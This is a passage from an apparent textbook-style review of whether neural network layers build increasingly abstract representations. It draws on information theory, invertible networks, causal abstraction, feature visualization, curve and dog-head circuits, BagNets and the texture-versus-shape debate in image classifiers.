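Mutual information makes the argument precise. The mutual information I(X; T) between the input X and a layer's representation T is the average reduction in uncertainty about X from learning T. If each layer depends only on the one before, then

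I(X; T₁) ≥ I(X; T₂) ≥ I(X; T₃) ≥ …

This is the data-processing inequality, which the parity network illustrates. If its sixteen input patterns are equally likely, the input contains 4 bits of information. The hidden layer's five codes contain about 2.03 bits, because the codes for one, two or three active inputs each cover several patterns. The output contains 1 bit, and none of the lost information was needed to compute it.

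Even if every step held, the argument would establish abstraction only in the sense of invariance. A classifier could discard the shapes of animals and keep the textures of their fur, losing much detail without coming closer to our concept of a cat. Whether image classifiers progress from edges and textures to objects is an empirical question, discussed in the next section.

### Skip connections and deleted layers

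Direct connections can invalidate the first step of the argument. In the exclusive-or network, the single hidden unit contains only about 0.81 bits of information about the input, while the output contains 1 bit because it also receives the inputs directly. Similarly, a single token's vector in a transformer can gain information about the rest of the text at every layer through attention.

The skip connections of residual networks have a subtler effect. If we count the running sum as the layer, each sum still depends only on the one before, so its information about the input cannot grow. But the part that computes something new, called a residual module, does not simply build on the features from the module below. Veit, Wilber and Belongie (2016), in *Residual Networks Behave Like Ensembles of Relatively Shallow Networks*, show this by expanding the sums. After two modules the result is

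y₂ = y₀ + f₁(y₀) + f₂(y₀ + f₁(y₀)),

so the second module receives the original input mixed with the first module's output. At every module, data can go through or around, which gives 2ⁿ paths through n modules.

They tested what this means for trained networks by deleting modules without retraining. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, deleting any one layer of a 15-layer VGG network reduced its accuracy to chance. Deleting one module from a 54-module residual network usually made no noticeable difference, though deleting one that shrinks the image maps had a modest effect. With ten modules deleted, about a thousandth of the paths remained, and the error rate was still around 0.2. Swapping modules, so that some later operations came before earlier ones, also raised the error gradually.

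If each module depended heavily on features the previous one had just built, these changes should have severely damaged performance. A layer's number is therefore a poor guide to its level of composition in such a network. More than 95% of the paths go through 19 to 35 of the 54 modules, and the paths that contribute most to training are even shorter. But the experiment measured only classification error. Shuffling the modules does harm, so their order clearly matters to some extent, and a module the network can do without may still contribute when it is present.

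### Networks that discard nothing

The step about training removing unneeded information faces a more direct counterexample. Jacobsen, Smeulders and Oyallon (2018), in *i-RevNet*, built image classifiers whose every layer can be run backwards to recover the exact input, right up to the final readout. Each block splits its representation into two halves, a and b, and leaves out no information in producing the next pair:

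(a, b) → (b, a + F(b))

F can be any function, including one that discards information. To undo the block, we take b from the first position, compute F(b), and subtract it from the second position to get a. The network also has to shrink its image maps without pooling, so it moves neighbouring pixels into separate maps, which lowers the resolution but keeps all the numbers.

Jacobsen and colleagues trained two versions on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in a thousand categories, and compared them with ordinary residual networks.

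| Network | Recovers its input exactly | Error on ImageNet | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet, 50 layers | no | 24.7% | 26 million |
| RevNet, 56 layers | no | 25.2% | 28 million |
| i-RevNet, widened early layers | yes | 24.7% | 181 million |
| i-RevNet, constant size | yes | 26.7% | 29 million |

The invertible network of ordinary size was slightly worse, and the one that matched the ResNet needed about seven times as many parameters. Still, a network can evidently classify well without discarding information before the readout. The readout then discards information by averaging over positions and projecting the result onto the thousand classes.

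Jacobsen and colleagues propose that successive layers contract the variation that does not matter and make the classes easier to separate linearly. The input can still be recovered perfectly after contraction, because two points can move very close together without coinciding. They also found that the inverse is very sensitive to small changes in many directions, so a little noise in the representation could lead to a quite different reconstruction. The representation keeps the detail, but in differences so small that a later layer might make little use of them.

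This was an existence proof with a specially designed network. Ordinary image classifiers contain operations that lose information, such as pooling, and earlier researchers had trouble recovering images from their deeper layers. A later result for language models is more general. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that standard transformers that read from left to right almost surely give different texts different final vectors at their last token. The proof treats the distance between two texts' vectors as a function of the network's weights. This function is so smooth that it is either zero for all weights or zero only on a vanishingly small set of them. The paper gives weights for which it is not zero, which rules out the first case. Random initial weights therefore miss that set with probability 1, and the paper shows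 that gradient descent does not move them into it.

They also looked for coincidences among 100,000 texts, about 5 billion pairs, and found none in any of the models. In Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, the smallest distance between the vectors of two texts was 0.001 in the first layer, 0.129 in the middle and 0.620 in the last. An algorithm that tries candidate tokens one position at a time recovered 100 texts of 20 tokens exactly from a layer of GPT-2 Small. It needed the layer's vectors for all the tokens, although the theorem implies that the last token's vector is enough in principle to identify the text.

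These results apply only to vectors that come from actual text. *Language Model Memory and Memory Models for Language* (2026) stresses that a transformer is not strictly invertible in the mathematical sense, because its components map some different vectors to the same one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) adds that even when only one text fits, finding it efficiently is difficult. Still, the results mean that we cannot call the deeper layers of a language model abstract because they have lost the exact wording. Any invariance to wording in these layers must be approximate, and its degree depends on how small the remaining differences between vectors are.

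Bengio and colleagues argued against discarding too much information, because it is hard to know in advance what later tasks will need. They recommended separating the factors that vary in the data and keeping as much information about them as is practical.

### The information bottleneck dispute

The information bottleneck theory was the most detailed defence of the opposite view, that good networks succeed by discarding information about their input. Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Naftali Tishby presented their evidence in *Opening the Black Box of Deep Neural Networks via Information* (2017). They plotted each layer as a point on the information plane, whose axes are the layer's information about the input, I(X; T), and its information about the correct output, I(T; Y), and tracked the points during training.

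Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby's main network had layers of 12, 10, 7, 5, 4, 3 and 2 units and learned to sort inputs into two classes. The layers first gained information about the correct output in a short fitting phase, then lost information about the input in a much longer compression phase. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby attributed this loss to the randomness of stochastic gradient descent, which computes each weight update from a small sample of examples. Late in training, the random differences between samples are larger than the average update, so the weights drift almost like a particle in a fluid. They also credited compression for the network's success on new inputs, according to *A Survey of Safety and Trustworthiness of Deep Neural Networks* (2018).

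Andrew Saxe and colleagues challenged each of these claims in 2018. The original network's units used tanh, a function that levels off at −1 and 1. When Saxe and colleagues replaced it with ReLU, the function max(0, x) that most networks used by then, the compression phase disappeared, and networks without compression could still do well on new inputs. They also found compression in tanh networks trained on all the examples at once, which removes the randomness that was supposed to cause it.

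Much of this is due to how the information was estimated. Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby divided the range of each unit's activity into bins and treated all values in a bin as equal. For example, with thirty bins between −1 and 1, if two inputs give a tanh unit sums of 0.2 and 0.4, its activities are about 0.20 and 0.38, which fall into different bins. If training makes the weights ten times larger, the sums become 2 and 4 and the activities about 0.96 and 0.999, which both fall into the last bin. The estimated information therefore falls, although the two activities still differ. A ReLU unit's activity has no upper limit, so larger weights spread its values out instead.

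The survey cites Ziv Goldfeld and colleagues for the same point, that the plots show the information in the binned activities, not the information in the layer. *Information Theoretic Interpretation of Deep learning* (2018) notes that the information in a layer is hard even to define usefully for a deterministic network with continuous activities. If a layer gives every input its own representation, as in an i-RevNet, its information about a finite set of inputs stays constant throughout.

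Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby rejected their critics' way of estimating information. *Visualizing Information Bottleneck through Variational Inference* (2022) later used another estimator on a network that classified handwritten digits and again found fitting followed by compression. The two phases are therefore not limited to one small network, but they depend on the estimator and the type of unit, so they are weak evidence for a general law that training discards information. The binned measure may still detect the contraction that Jacobsen and colleagues describe, in which representations can move closer together without any loss of information. Inputs can share a bin because their representations have moved closer in this way.

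### Attempts to measure abstraction

Other researchers have tried to measure how abstraction changes with depth, and their results depend on which sense they measure. Ilin, Watson and Kozma (2017), in *Abstraction hierarchy in deep learning neural networks*, used class-based correlations between activity levels in networks trained on CIFAR-10. Their measure tended to rise a little from layer to layer, with occasional larger jumps, and convolutional and pooling layers affected it differently. They suggest that the jumps may mark transitions between levels of abstraction. Since the measure is based on the classes the network was trained to tell apart, a rise may show only that the layers are getting closer to the required output.

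Intrinsic dimension is the number of coordinates needed to specify where a point lies within a set, and it does not depend on labels. A curved line has an intrinsic dimension of 1 even in a space with thousands of axes. In 2019, Alessio Ansuini and colleagues estimated the intrinsic dimension of representations in image classifiers from each point's distances to its two nearest neighbours. In a set with d dimensions, the probability that the second neighbour is more than r times as far away as the first is r⁻ᵈ. The second neighbour is therefore more than twice as far away for half of the points on a line, but for only about one in a thousand points in a ten-dimensional set.

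The intrinsic dimension rose with depth and then fell towards the output, and it was always far smaller than the number of units. The networks with the lowest values in their last hidden layer tended to classify best. The fall fits the idea that later layers remove irrelevant variation, but the rise does not fit steady progress towards abstraction. The rise probably occurs because the early layers enlarge some variations that were too small, compared with others, to affect the estimate. The functions these layers compute cannot add new dimensions to the images.

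In *Statistical Signatures of Abstraction in Deep Neural Networks*, Caputo and Marsili (2024) studied a deep belief network, a stack of layers that learns the statistics of its data without labels. They describe each layer as detecting some features and removing them, so that deeper layers receive information that depends less on context. A model with only pairwise interactions between units described the shallow layers well. With depth, the representation approached the Hierarchical Feature Model, a statistical model that does not depend on the particular data. This is another form of abstraction, close to invariance but applied to the kind of data as well as to individual inputs. A representation can be abstract in this sense whether or not its deeper units correspond to human categories.

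### Mappings that fit any algorithm

Causal abstraction tests what the network computes and not just how its representations are arranged, but the result depends on the mapping between the network and the algorithm. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if we allow any reversible mapping, however complicated, every algorithm for a task is an abstraction of every network that performs that task. Their theorem assumes that the possible inputs can be listed, that every layer gives different inputs different representations, that each possible output would result from some activity in each layer, and that the network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables.

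The assumption that different inputs produce different activity helps explain why. It lets a sufficiently complicated mapping recover the input from a layer's activity, run the algorithm itself, and select an activity that makes the network produce the algorithm's answer. The mapping then contains the algorithm, and the network contributes little more than a record of the input. The proof by Nikolaou and colleagues suggests that this assumption is realistic for language models.

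Sutter and colleagues then trained such mappings. On the pairs task, rotations had matched the algorithm much less well in a network's third layer than in its first. With a more flexible, nonlinear mapping, the match was nearly perfect in every layer, and even a network with random weights reached more than 80% accuracy. They also used a language task in which a model completes sentences such as "Friends Juana and Kristi found a mango at the bar. Kristi gave it to". Nonlinear mappings fitted an algorithm for this task perfectly to untrained models of every size they tried. In a model with 410 million parameters, which began to learn the task only around training step 3,000, a sufficiently complex mapping fitted almost perfectly throughout training, while the fit of linear mappings rose roughly with the model's performance.

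The theorem guarantees that a mapping exists, but not that training can find it. In the pairs task, an algorithm that just copied the first object stayed at about 50% with every mapping tried.

Geiger and colleagues accept the theorem and compare it to older arguments by the philosophers Hilary Putnam and John Searle that almost any physical system implements any computation if the definition is loose enough. They reply that a mapping can show that a network implements an algorithm without making the algorithm a good explanation, which should also predict behaviour on inputs not used to find the mapping. For example, a child who solves the pairs task with shapes and faces by judging each pair and comparing the judgements should also be able to solve it with arrows that point up or down. A mapping that only looks up known inputs gives no such prediction. Geiger and colleagues cite work in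 which variables found with linear mappings helped predict a language model's behaviour on new variants of a task.

This reply makes linear mappings attractive, but they can also mislead. In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) imagine a language model with an extra unit that is −1 for a masculine subject and 1 for a feminine one and has no outgoing connections. Another direction in the same layer controls whether the next verb is singular or plural. Let a be the extra unit's activity and b the position along the verb direction, with −0.5 for a singular verb and 0.5 for a plural one. "The man" is then at (−1, −0.5) and "the woman" at (1, −0.5). Suppose a researcher replaces the coordinate of "the man" along the diagonal between the two directions, which is proportional to a + b, with that of "the woman". This moves the point for "the man" by (1, 1), to (0, 0.5), and the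 verb becomes plural. Gender then seems to control the verb's number, although the model never uses the extra unit.

Sutter and colleagues found such parasite features in real models, using a rotation followed by a linear change to only two coordinates. In one model, they could make the subject's gender control whether the verb was singular or plural, although English has no such rule. Llama-3.1-8B might plausibly represent whether to carry a one when it adds two-digit numbers, and swapping the feature they found for this had the expected effect, such as changing the answer to 27 + 64 from 91 to 81. But removing the two directions involved reduced the model's accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing two random directions left it at about 99.1%. This is strong evidence that the model does not use that feature to add, though not proof, because other parts of the model could have compensated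 for the loss.

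## The feature hierarchy in convolutional image classifiers

In the standard picture of a convolutional image classifier, units in the first layer respond to edges and patches of colour, and units in the next few layers to textures. Later units respond to parts of objects, such as eyes and wheels, and units near the output to whole objects. *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture* (Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues, 2018) quotes a well-known version from a 2015 review by Yann LeCun and colleagues, in which intermediate layers recognise "parts of familiar objects" and later layers detect objects as combinations of these parts.

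The idea of a feature hierarchy combines two claims, that each kind of feature appears at a certain depth and that the network computes the later features from the earlier ones. People often add a third claim about how the network uses these features, that it labels a photograph "car" because it has found wheels and windows in the right places. The third claim doesn't follow from the first two, because a network could have such a hierarchy and still classify cars by the look of their paint.

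### From the visual cortex to trained networks

The idea of a feature hierarchy comes from neuroscience. David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel recorded from neurons in the primary visual cortex of cats and found that many respond to edges of one orientation in a small region of the visual field. *The Giant Hippocampus* (2026) presents this 1962 result as the biological precedent for convolution. Hubel and Wiesel distinguished simple cells, which respond only if the edge is in the right position, from complex cells, which respond to the same orientation over a range of positions. They proposed that each complex cell receives input from several simple cells that prefer the same orientation at neighbouring positions.

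In 1980 Kunihiko Fukushima built a network on this proposal, the neocognitron, which alternates layers of S-cells and C-cells. An S-cell responds to a particular pattern in a small patch of the layer below. All the S-cells in a sheet share the same weights, so the sheet detects its pattern anywhere in that layer. A C-cell turns on if any of a small group of neighbouring S-cells in one sheet is active, so it tolerates small shifts. These are early forms of convolution and pooling. Fukushima stacked three pairs of these layers, so that later layers could detect combinations of earlier patterns while depending less and less on their exact positions.

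The neocognitron learned without labels. S-cells competed, the most active cell strengthened its connections to the active inputs, and the other cells in its sheet changed in the same way. After repeated exposure to the digits 0 to 4, the network's last layer responded differently to each digit, even when the digits were shifted or somewhat distorted. In 1989 LeCun and colleagues trained convolutional networks with back-propagation instead, so the error at the output shaped the features in every layer. In 2012 AlexNet, an eight-layer network by Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton, won the ImageNet competition with an error rate of 16.4%, against 26.1% for the runner-up. Many researchers then began to study what such networks had learned.

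The first layer is easy to study because its weights apply directly to pixels, so we can display each kernel as a small picture. Many kernels are Gabor filters, which look like parallel light and dark stripes that fade towards the border and which respond to edges of one orientation. Most of the others look like blobs of colour. *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski et al., 2014) notes that these patterns are so common that their absence makes researchers suspect a bug. Weights in deeper layers apply to the feature maps of the layer below, so displaying them reveals little, and researchers had to develop other methods.

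### Projecting activity back to the pixels

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, traced the activity of a deep unit back to the pixels that caused it. They ran a network similar to AlexNet on a photograph and set every activation in one layer to zero except one. They then reversed the network's operations one at a time. To undo pooling, they used the position of the largest value in each window, which they had recorded during the forward pass. If a window contained 3, 7, 1 and 2, they put the 7 back in its original place and zeros in the others. Next they set negative values to zero and applied the layer's own kernels, flipped in both directions, to spread each value over the patch that had produced it. Repeating these steps down to the input gave a picture of the structures that had excited the unit.

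Zeiler and Fergus took a random sample of feature maps from each layer and displayed each map's nine strongest responses to held-out photographs. Second-layer maps responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and third-layer maps to text and to textures such as mesh. Fourth-layer maps were more class-specific, responding to dog faces and birds' legs, for example. Fifth-layer maps responded to entire objects, such as keyboards and dogs, in varying poses. The nine photographs for one fifth-layer map seemed to have little in common, but the projections showed that the map responded to the grass in the background.

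Zeiler and Fergus's visualizations are still the best-known evidence for the standard picture, but they depend on people naming what nine extreme cases share. Each projection also uses pooling positions recorded from a particular photograph, so it resembles a piece of that photograph. Zeiler and Fergus therefore added more objective tests. They shifted, rotated and rescaled five images and measured how much the internal representations changed. Small changes to the images had a dramatic effect in the first layer and a much smaller one in the seventh, so the deeper layer was more invariant. The output was stable when an object moved or changed size, but usually not when it rotated.

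They also covered the same part of the face, such as the left eye, in photographs of five dogs, and recorded whether each unit's activity rose or fell. They compared these patterns between dogs by Hamming distance, so a low score means that hiding the part had a similar effect on every dog. In the fifth layer the scores were 0.067 and 0.069 for the eyes and 0.079 for the nose, against 0.107 for random places. This layer therefore seems to encode something about the parts of a dog's face that is shared between dogs. In the seventh layer the difference almost disappeared, with scores of about 0.07 for the parts and 0.073 for random places.

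Zeiler and Fergus also tested which parts of an image the classifier uses by sliding a grey square over a photograph and recording the output at each position. When the square hid the face of a Pomeranian, the probability of "pomeranian" fell sharply, and the most probable label became "tennis ball" because the photograph also showed a ball. The experiment also showed that the most active feature is not always the one that matters most for the decision. In a photograph of a car, the strongest fifth-layer map responded to text on the car, but the output depended most on the wheel.

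### Optimizing an image to excite a unit

Feature visualization makes a new image instead of starting from a photograph. Back-propagation normally calculates how to change the weights to reduce the error, but it can also calculate how to change the pixels to increase a unit's activity. If x is the image and a(x) is the activity of the unit, the procedure starts with random noise and repeats the step

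x ← x + η ∂a/∂x,

where η is a small constant and the weights stay fixed. Dumitru Erhan and colleagues introduced this idea in 2009.

Without further constraints, optimising an image to excite a unit strongly produces mostly meaningless fine-grained noise. *Feature Visualization* (2017) describes three kinds of remedy. The first penalises differences between neighbouring pixels or blurs the image at each step. The second shifts, rotates or rescales the image slightly before each step, so that only patterns that survive these changes can build up. The third uses a model trained on photographs to restrict the search to images that resemble real ones. This gives the most realistic pictures, but makes it hard to tell which details come from the classifier and which from the other model.

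Optimizing an image to excite a unit can separate the features that excite it from those that merely accompany them in photographs, but it usually produces only one example. Optimizing several images together, while rewarding differences between them, produces a more varied set. In InceptionV1, an image classifier from 2014 also known as GoogLeNet, a single optimized image for one unit showed eyes and downward curves, as if the unit detected the tops of dogs' heads. The more varied set included images without eyes and suggested that the unit mostly responded to fur. Photographs supported this reading, including one of a spoon with a texture and colour similar to dog fur. It can therefore be hard to tell a part detector from a texture detector by eye. A later section considers how far such images can be trusted.

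Many researchers still judge the feature hierarchy by eye. *CNN-Based Retinal OCT Classification* (2026) displays 16 feature maps from each of eight layers of a network that classifies eye scans. It describes a progression from edges to textures to sparse, localised responses, and concludes that the maps are consistent with increasing abstraction. This is weak evidence, because deeper maps also look sparser and more localised when they have lower resolution and their units respond to rarer patterns, whether or not those patterns are meaningful parts.

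### Transferring layers to another task

Yosinski and colleagues measured how general the features are without relying on human interpretation. They split the thousand ImageNet classes at random into two sets of 500, A and B, and trained an eight-layer network on each. They then copied the first n layers of the A network, froze them, and trained new layers on top to classify B. If the copied features are as useful for B as for A, the new network should do as well as the one trained entirely on B, which classified 62.5% of images correctly.

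Accuracy could also fall because training adjusts neighbouring layers to each other, and training new upper layers may not restore that fit, even on the original task. To control for this, Yosinski and colleagues also copied the first n layers of the B network and retrained the rest on B.

| Layers copied and frozen | Control: copied from the same task | Copied from the other task | Main cause of the loss on the other task |
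|---|---|---|---|
| 1, or 1–2 | no loss | almost no loss | none |
| 1–3 | some loss | slight loss | broken links between layers |
| 1–4, or 1–5 | largest losses | larger loss | broken links between layers |
| 1–6, or 1–7 | almost no loss | larger loss, 8 points by layer 7 | features specific to the first task |

Without the control, the drops in accuracy in the middle of the network would have looked like evidence of specialised features. The two sets were also similar, since each contained about half of the cats and half of the dogs. When Yosinski and colleagues instead put man-made things in one set and natural things in the other, accuracy fell by 25 percentage points by layer 7, compared with 8 for the similar sets.

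When the copied layers continued to learn on the new task, the networks did better than those trained only on that task, by 1.6 points on average. Even the specialised layers were therefore a good starting point. These results support a progression from general to specific features. That fits the standard picture but does not establish that later layers detect parts of objects. A layer that detected animal fur, and no animal parts, would also transfer poorly to furniture.

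### Counting detectors in each layer

Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017), in *Network Dissection*, replaced the researcher's eye with a score for the match between active and labelled areas, the comparison described earlier. The labels covered 1,197 concepts, including materials and whole scenes. In this work a unit means one kernel together with its whole map. For each unit they found the activity level that it exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions, enlarged its map to the size of the image, and marked the area above that level. If M is the marked area and L is the area that people labelled with a concept, the score is their intersection over union, added up over all the relevant images:

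IoU = Σ|M ∩ L| / Σ|M ∪ L|.

Bau and colleagues count a unit as a detector of its best-matching concept if the score exceeds 0.04. This threshold is low, since M and L need to overlap on only about 8% of their area if they are the same size. But a unit active at random positions would score at most about 0.005, so a score of 0.04 is unlikely to arise by chance. The score also penalizes common concepts. If a colour covers a tenth of all pixels, a unit active at 0.5% of positions can score at most about 0.05 for it, even if it responds to nothing else.

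A longer version of the study, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), also gives counts that do not depend on this score. People wrote a short description of each unit based on the image patches that activated it most, and other people judged whether the description was right. The table shows the accepted descriptions for an AlexNet trained to recognise scenes, such as kitchens and coasts.

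| | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Layer 3 | Layer 4 | Layer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All units | 96 | 256 | 384 | 384 | 256 |
| Units with an accepted description | 57 | 126 | 247 | 258 | 194 |
| Colour | 36 | 45 | 44 | 19 | 12 |
| Texture | 19 | 53 | 64 | 72 | 23 |
| Material | 0 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 8 |
| Part | 0 | 0 | 13 | 17 | 16 |
| Object | 2 | 22 | 109 | 127 | 114 |
| Scene | 0 | 4 | 15 | 14 | 21 |

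Colours and textures fall from 96% of the accepted descriptions in the first layer to 18% in the fifth, while objects rise from 4% to 59%, which supports the broad trend. But the table does not show a stage of parts before objects. Object units outnumber part units in every layer, and the second layer has 22 object units and no part units. By the receptive-field rule given earlier, a second-layer unit in AlexNet depends on a patch only 51 pixels across, so many of these object units probably respond to a texture or small shape typical of the object. A second group of people who checked the descriptions agreed with 68% of those for objects in the second layer and 90% in the fifth.

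In the rotation test described earlier, a full rotation reduced the number of different concepts with a matching unit in AlexNet's fifth layer by 80%, and partial rotations reduced it by less. When the researchers retrained the layers above the fifth, accuracy was 51.7% with the rotated representation and 51.9% with the original. A layer with few detectors could therefore be just as useful for recognising objects.

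### From curves to cars and dog heads

None of these methods tests whether the network builds its later features from the earlier ones. To test this, researchers have to study the weights between the features. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020) did this for InceptionV1 in *Zoom In*. They call a set of features, together with the weights that connect them, a "circuit".

Their most thorough example is a family of ten curve detectors in the network's fifth layer, each responding to curves of one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels. Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (2020), in *Curve Detectors*, found that images optimized to excite these units always contained curves, even when the procedure rewarded variety. Simple drawings of curves raised the units' activity to as much as 24 standard deviations above average, and changes of colour or brightness made little difference. Nick Cammarata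 also sorted over 800 photographs by hand without seeing how one of the units had responded to them. The unit had responded most strongly to curves of the right orientation. It was active in only 11% of cases, usually weakly. Curves and imperfect curves accounted for 55% of its total activity, and the researchers attribute the rest to noisy images and subtle curves that the sorting missed.

The network builds these detectors in stages:

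1. First-layer units detect edges of particular orientations.
2. Third-layer units detect very small curves, made up of short edges.
3. Fourth-layer units detect larger curves, but many also respond weakly to curves that face the opposite way.
4. Each fifth-layer curve detector receives the fourth-layer curve maps through 5×5 grids of weights. For a fourth-layer unit with the same orientation, the positive weights form an arc, so the fifth-layer unit adds up short pieces of curve that lie end to end. For a fourth-layer unit with the opposite orientation, the weights along the arc are negative, which probably explains why the fifth-layer units no longer respond to curves facing the wrong way.
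5. Sixth-layer units combine curves into circles, spirals and three-dimensional shapes. One of them looks like another curve detector but responds to the rims of cups and pans seen at an angle.

To check this account, Cammarata, Goh and colleagues (*Curve Circuits*, 2021) set the weights of artificial curve detectors by hand. These detectors responded to drawn curves of various sizes and orientations in roughly the same way as the trained ones.

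The eighth layer contains a car detector. It has positive weights from window detectors at the top of its patch and from wheel detectors at the bottom, so it responds to these parts when they are arranged as in a car. Olah and colleagues have evidence for the beginning and end of the path from curves to wheels, but they do not follow the weights through the middle, which is a plausible guess. The next layer spreads the car feature over several units that mainly detect dogs, instead of keeping a separate car detector. Olah and colleagues call this superposition, and suggest that it saves units because cars and dogs rarely appear at the same place in an image.

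The dog-head circuit spans four layers. ImageNet has more than a hundred breeds of dog, and InceptionV1 has many units for dog features. Over three layers, one group of units responds to heads that face left and a mirror-image group responds to heads that face right. Each group has negative weights to the other, which sharpens the difference. Units in the next layer have positive weights from both groups, so they respond to a dog's head whichever way it faces. Olah and colleagues were surprised that training produced this solution instead of a simpler one that responds to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout. But the network also has more direct connections from the parts to the later head detectors, and the researchers had not yet tested their account by editing the weights when *Zoom In* appeared.

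Many units in InceptionV1 are hard to analyse this way because they respond to unrelated things. One responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Even the ten curve detectors leave gaps, since none responds to curves at certain orientations. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) used sparse autoencoders, a method explained in a later section, to find features along combinations of units. Some of these features responded to curves at exactly the orientations that the single units had missed. Gorton also examined a unit that had puzzled earlier researchers because it responded to curves at two very different orientations. The method split it mainly into two ordinary curve features and a third that still responded to both orientations. When Gorton made the method favour sparser descriptions, the third feature weakened and the other two grew stronger, which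 suggests that the third was an artefact.

Gorton presents these as examples, not as a systematic survey. They make the hierarchy more complete than it appeared from single units, but they also show that counting single units misses some features. *Uncovering Branch specialization in InceptionV1 using k sparse autoencoders* (2025) adds examples of superposition across layers, where the network spreads a feature over several layers and the feature therefore has no definite level in the hierarchy.

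### Classifying without assembling objects

A network may contain car detectors even if classification doesn't require them. *Approximating CNNs with Bag-of-local-Features models works surprisingly well on ImageNet* (Brendel and Bethge, 2019) introduced BagNets, classifiers that cannot assemble objects from distant parts. BagNets are residual networks in which 1×1 convolutions replace most of the 3×3 ones, so that even in the last layer each unit responds only to a patch 9, 17 or 33 pixels wide. A linear classifier gives each patch a score for every class, and the network averages the scores over all patches. This average doesn't depend on where the patches are, so an image of five separate wheels would provide more evidence for "bicycle" than an image of a bicycle.

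A patch 33 pixels across covers about 2% of an image 224 pixels across. With patches of this size, the correct class was among the network's top five answers for 87.6% of ImageNet photographs. With 17-pixel patches the figure was 80.5%, about the same as AlexNet's. An ordinary 50-layer residual network reaches 92.9%. The patches that provided the most evidence show how such small areas can be enough to classify an image. For the tench, a large fish, they often showed human fingers against a greenish background, because people photograph the fish while holding it up. For flamingos, they showed beaks.

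BagNets may well have the lower stages of the hierarchy, since they detect parts such as beaks. They lack the final step, in which parts in the right arrangement form an object. Their accuracy shows that classifying ImageNet images hardly requires this step, so the high accuracy of ordinary classifiers is not evidence that they perform it.

Brendel and Bethge also tested whether ordinary networks behave like BagNets. They replaced photographs with synthetic versions that kept the local texture but scrambled its arrangement. People found these images hard to recognise, but the accuracy of VGG-16 fell only from 90.1% to 79.4%. They also masked patches of a photograph one at a time, added up the changes in the evidence for the correct class, and compared the total with the change from masking all the patches at once. The two are equal if the network treats the patches independently. In VGG-16,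 patches more than 30 pixels apart hardly interacted. Interactions were stronger in deeper and more accurate networks, which therefore seem to combine information over larger distances.

### Texture and shape

Geirhos and colleagues used style transfer, which repaints one image with the textures of another, to make 1,280 images that each combined the shape of one category with the texture of a different one, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. AlexNet, VGG-16, GoogLeNet and ResNet-50 had all classified the original images correctly. People saw each combined image for 300 milliseconds and chose one of 16 categories. The researchers took the answers that matched either the shape or the texture and calculated the proportion that matched the shape.

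| | Answers that matched the shape |
|---|---|
| People | 95.9% |
| AlexNet | 42.9% |
| GoogLeNet (InceptionV1) | 31.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 22.1% |
| VGG-16 | 17.2% |

InceptionV1 therefore classified images by texture rather than shape more than two-thirds of the time, even though it computes shape features, including the curve detectors and the car detector described above.

Geirhos and colleagues then changed the training data by repainting every ImageNet photograph in the style of a randomly chosen painting, so that local texture no longer indicated the class. A ResNet-50 trained on these images chose the shape 81% of the time instead of 22%. A BagNet with 9-pixel patches ranked the correct class among its top five only 10% of the time on the repainted images, compared with 70% on ordinary ImageNet. An unrestricted ResNet-50 reached 79% on the repainted images. The repainted images thus do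 require a network to combine information over larger distances.

In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) raise four objections to the cue-conflict experiment. The textures also contained colour and local shapes, such as pieces of outline. The new texture covered the background as well as the object, so it filled more of the image than the competing shape. People answered by clicking on outline icons, which may have encouraged them to choose by shape. The most fundamental objection is that a network may prefer the more conspicuous of two conflicting cues without depending on it in ordinary photographs.

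Burgert and colleagues removed one cue at a time from images and measured how much of its original accuracy a network kept. They suppressed texture by smoothing away fine detail, overall shape by cutting each image into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the tiles, and local shape by doing the same with a 6×6 grid. A ResNet-50 with basic training kept 80% of its accuracy without texture, 83% without overall shape, and 28% without local shape. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. Twenty people who saw the same images kept 76% of their accuracy without local shape.

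The comparison between cues is less reliable than the comparison between people and networks, because the treatments were not equally strong. By the study's measures, smoothing with nearly the same settings left 52% of the texture, while shuffling with a 6×6 grid left only 18% of the shape. A network that depended equally on both cues would therefore have lost more accuracy from shuffling. Shuffling also creates false edges where the tiles meet, which could mislead the network.

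The two studies also disagree less than their titles suggest. Geirhos and colleagues define texture as a pattern whose statistics are the same across a region, and they allow it to contain small shapes, so an image filled with bottles counts as a bottle texture. Burgert and colleagues would therefore call some of this texture local shape. In both studies, older ImageNet classifiers need little information about an object's overall arrangement, as Brendel and Bethge found for VGG-16. According to *Semantic Apertures* (2026), earlier work by Baker and colleagues likewise found that convolutional networks may rely on local pieces of contour when the global shape is disrupted.

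Recent tests measure sensitivity to arrangement directly. Baker and Elder cut silhouettes in half horizontally, flipped the bottom half, and rejoined the halves to see whether networks could detect the change. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) points out that this does not work for symmetrical shapes and that silhouettes hide subtle differences. It instead uses anagrams, pairs of images that arrange the same patches into different objects. A network that only added up evidence from separate patches could not tell the two apart. Vision models differed in how well they processed these arrangements, so the results for older classifiers do not apply to all models. *Semantic Apertures* tests a related ability with images that show an unrelated scene inside an object's outline. It compares correct outlines with scrambled outlines,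 outlines from the wrong class, and no outline.

### What the architecture guarantees

The architecture sets an upper limit on the size of the pattern a unit can respond to. A first-layer unit in AlexNet receives input from a patch 11 pixels across, so it cannot respond to a whole dog unless the dog fits within that patch. Detectors for large objects can therefore appear only in deeper layers. However, the weak interactions between distant patches in VGG-16 suggest that deeper units often do not use their whole receptive fields.

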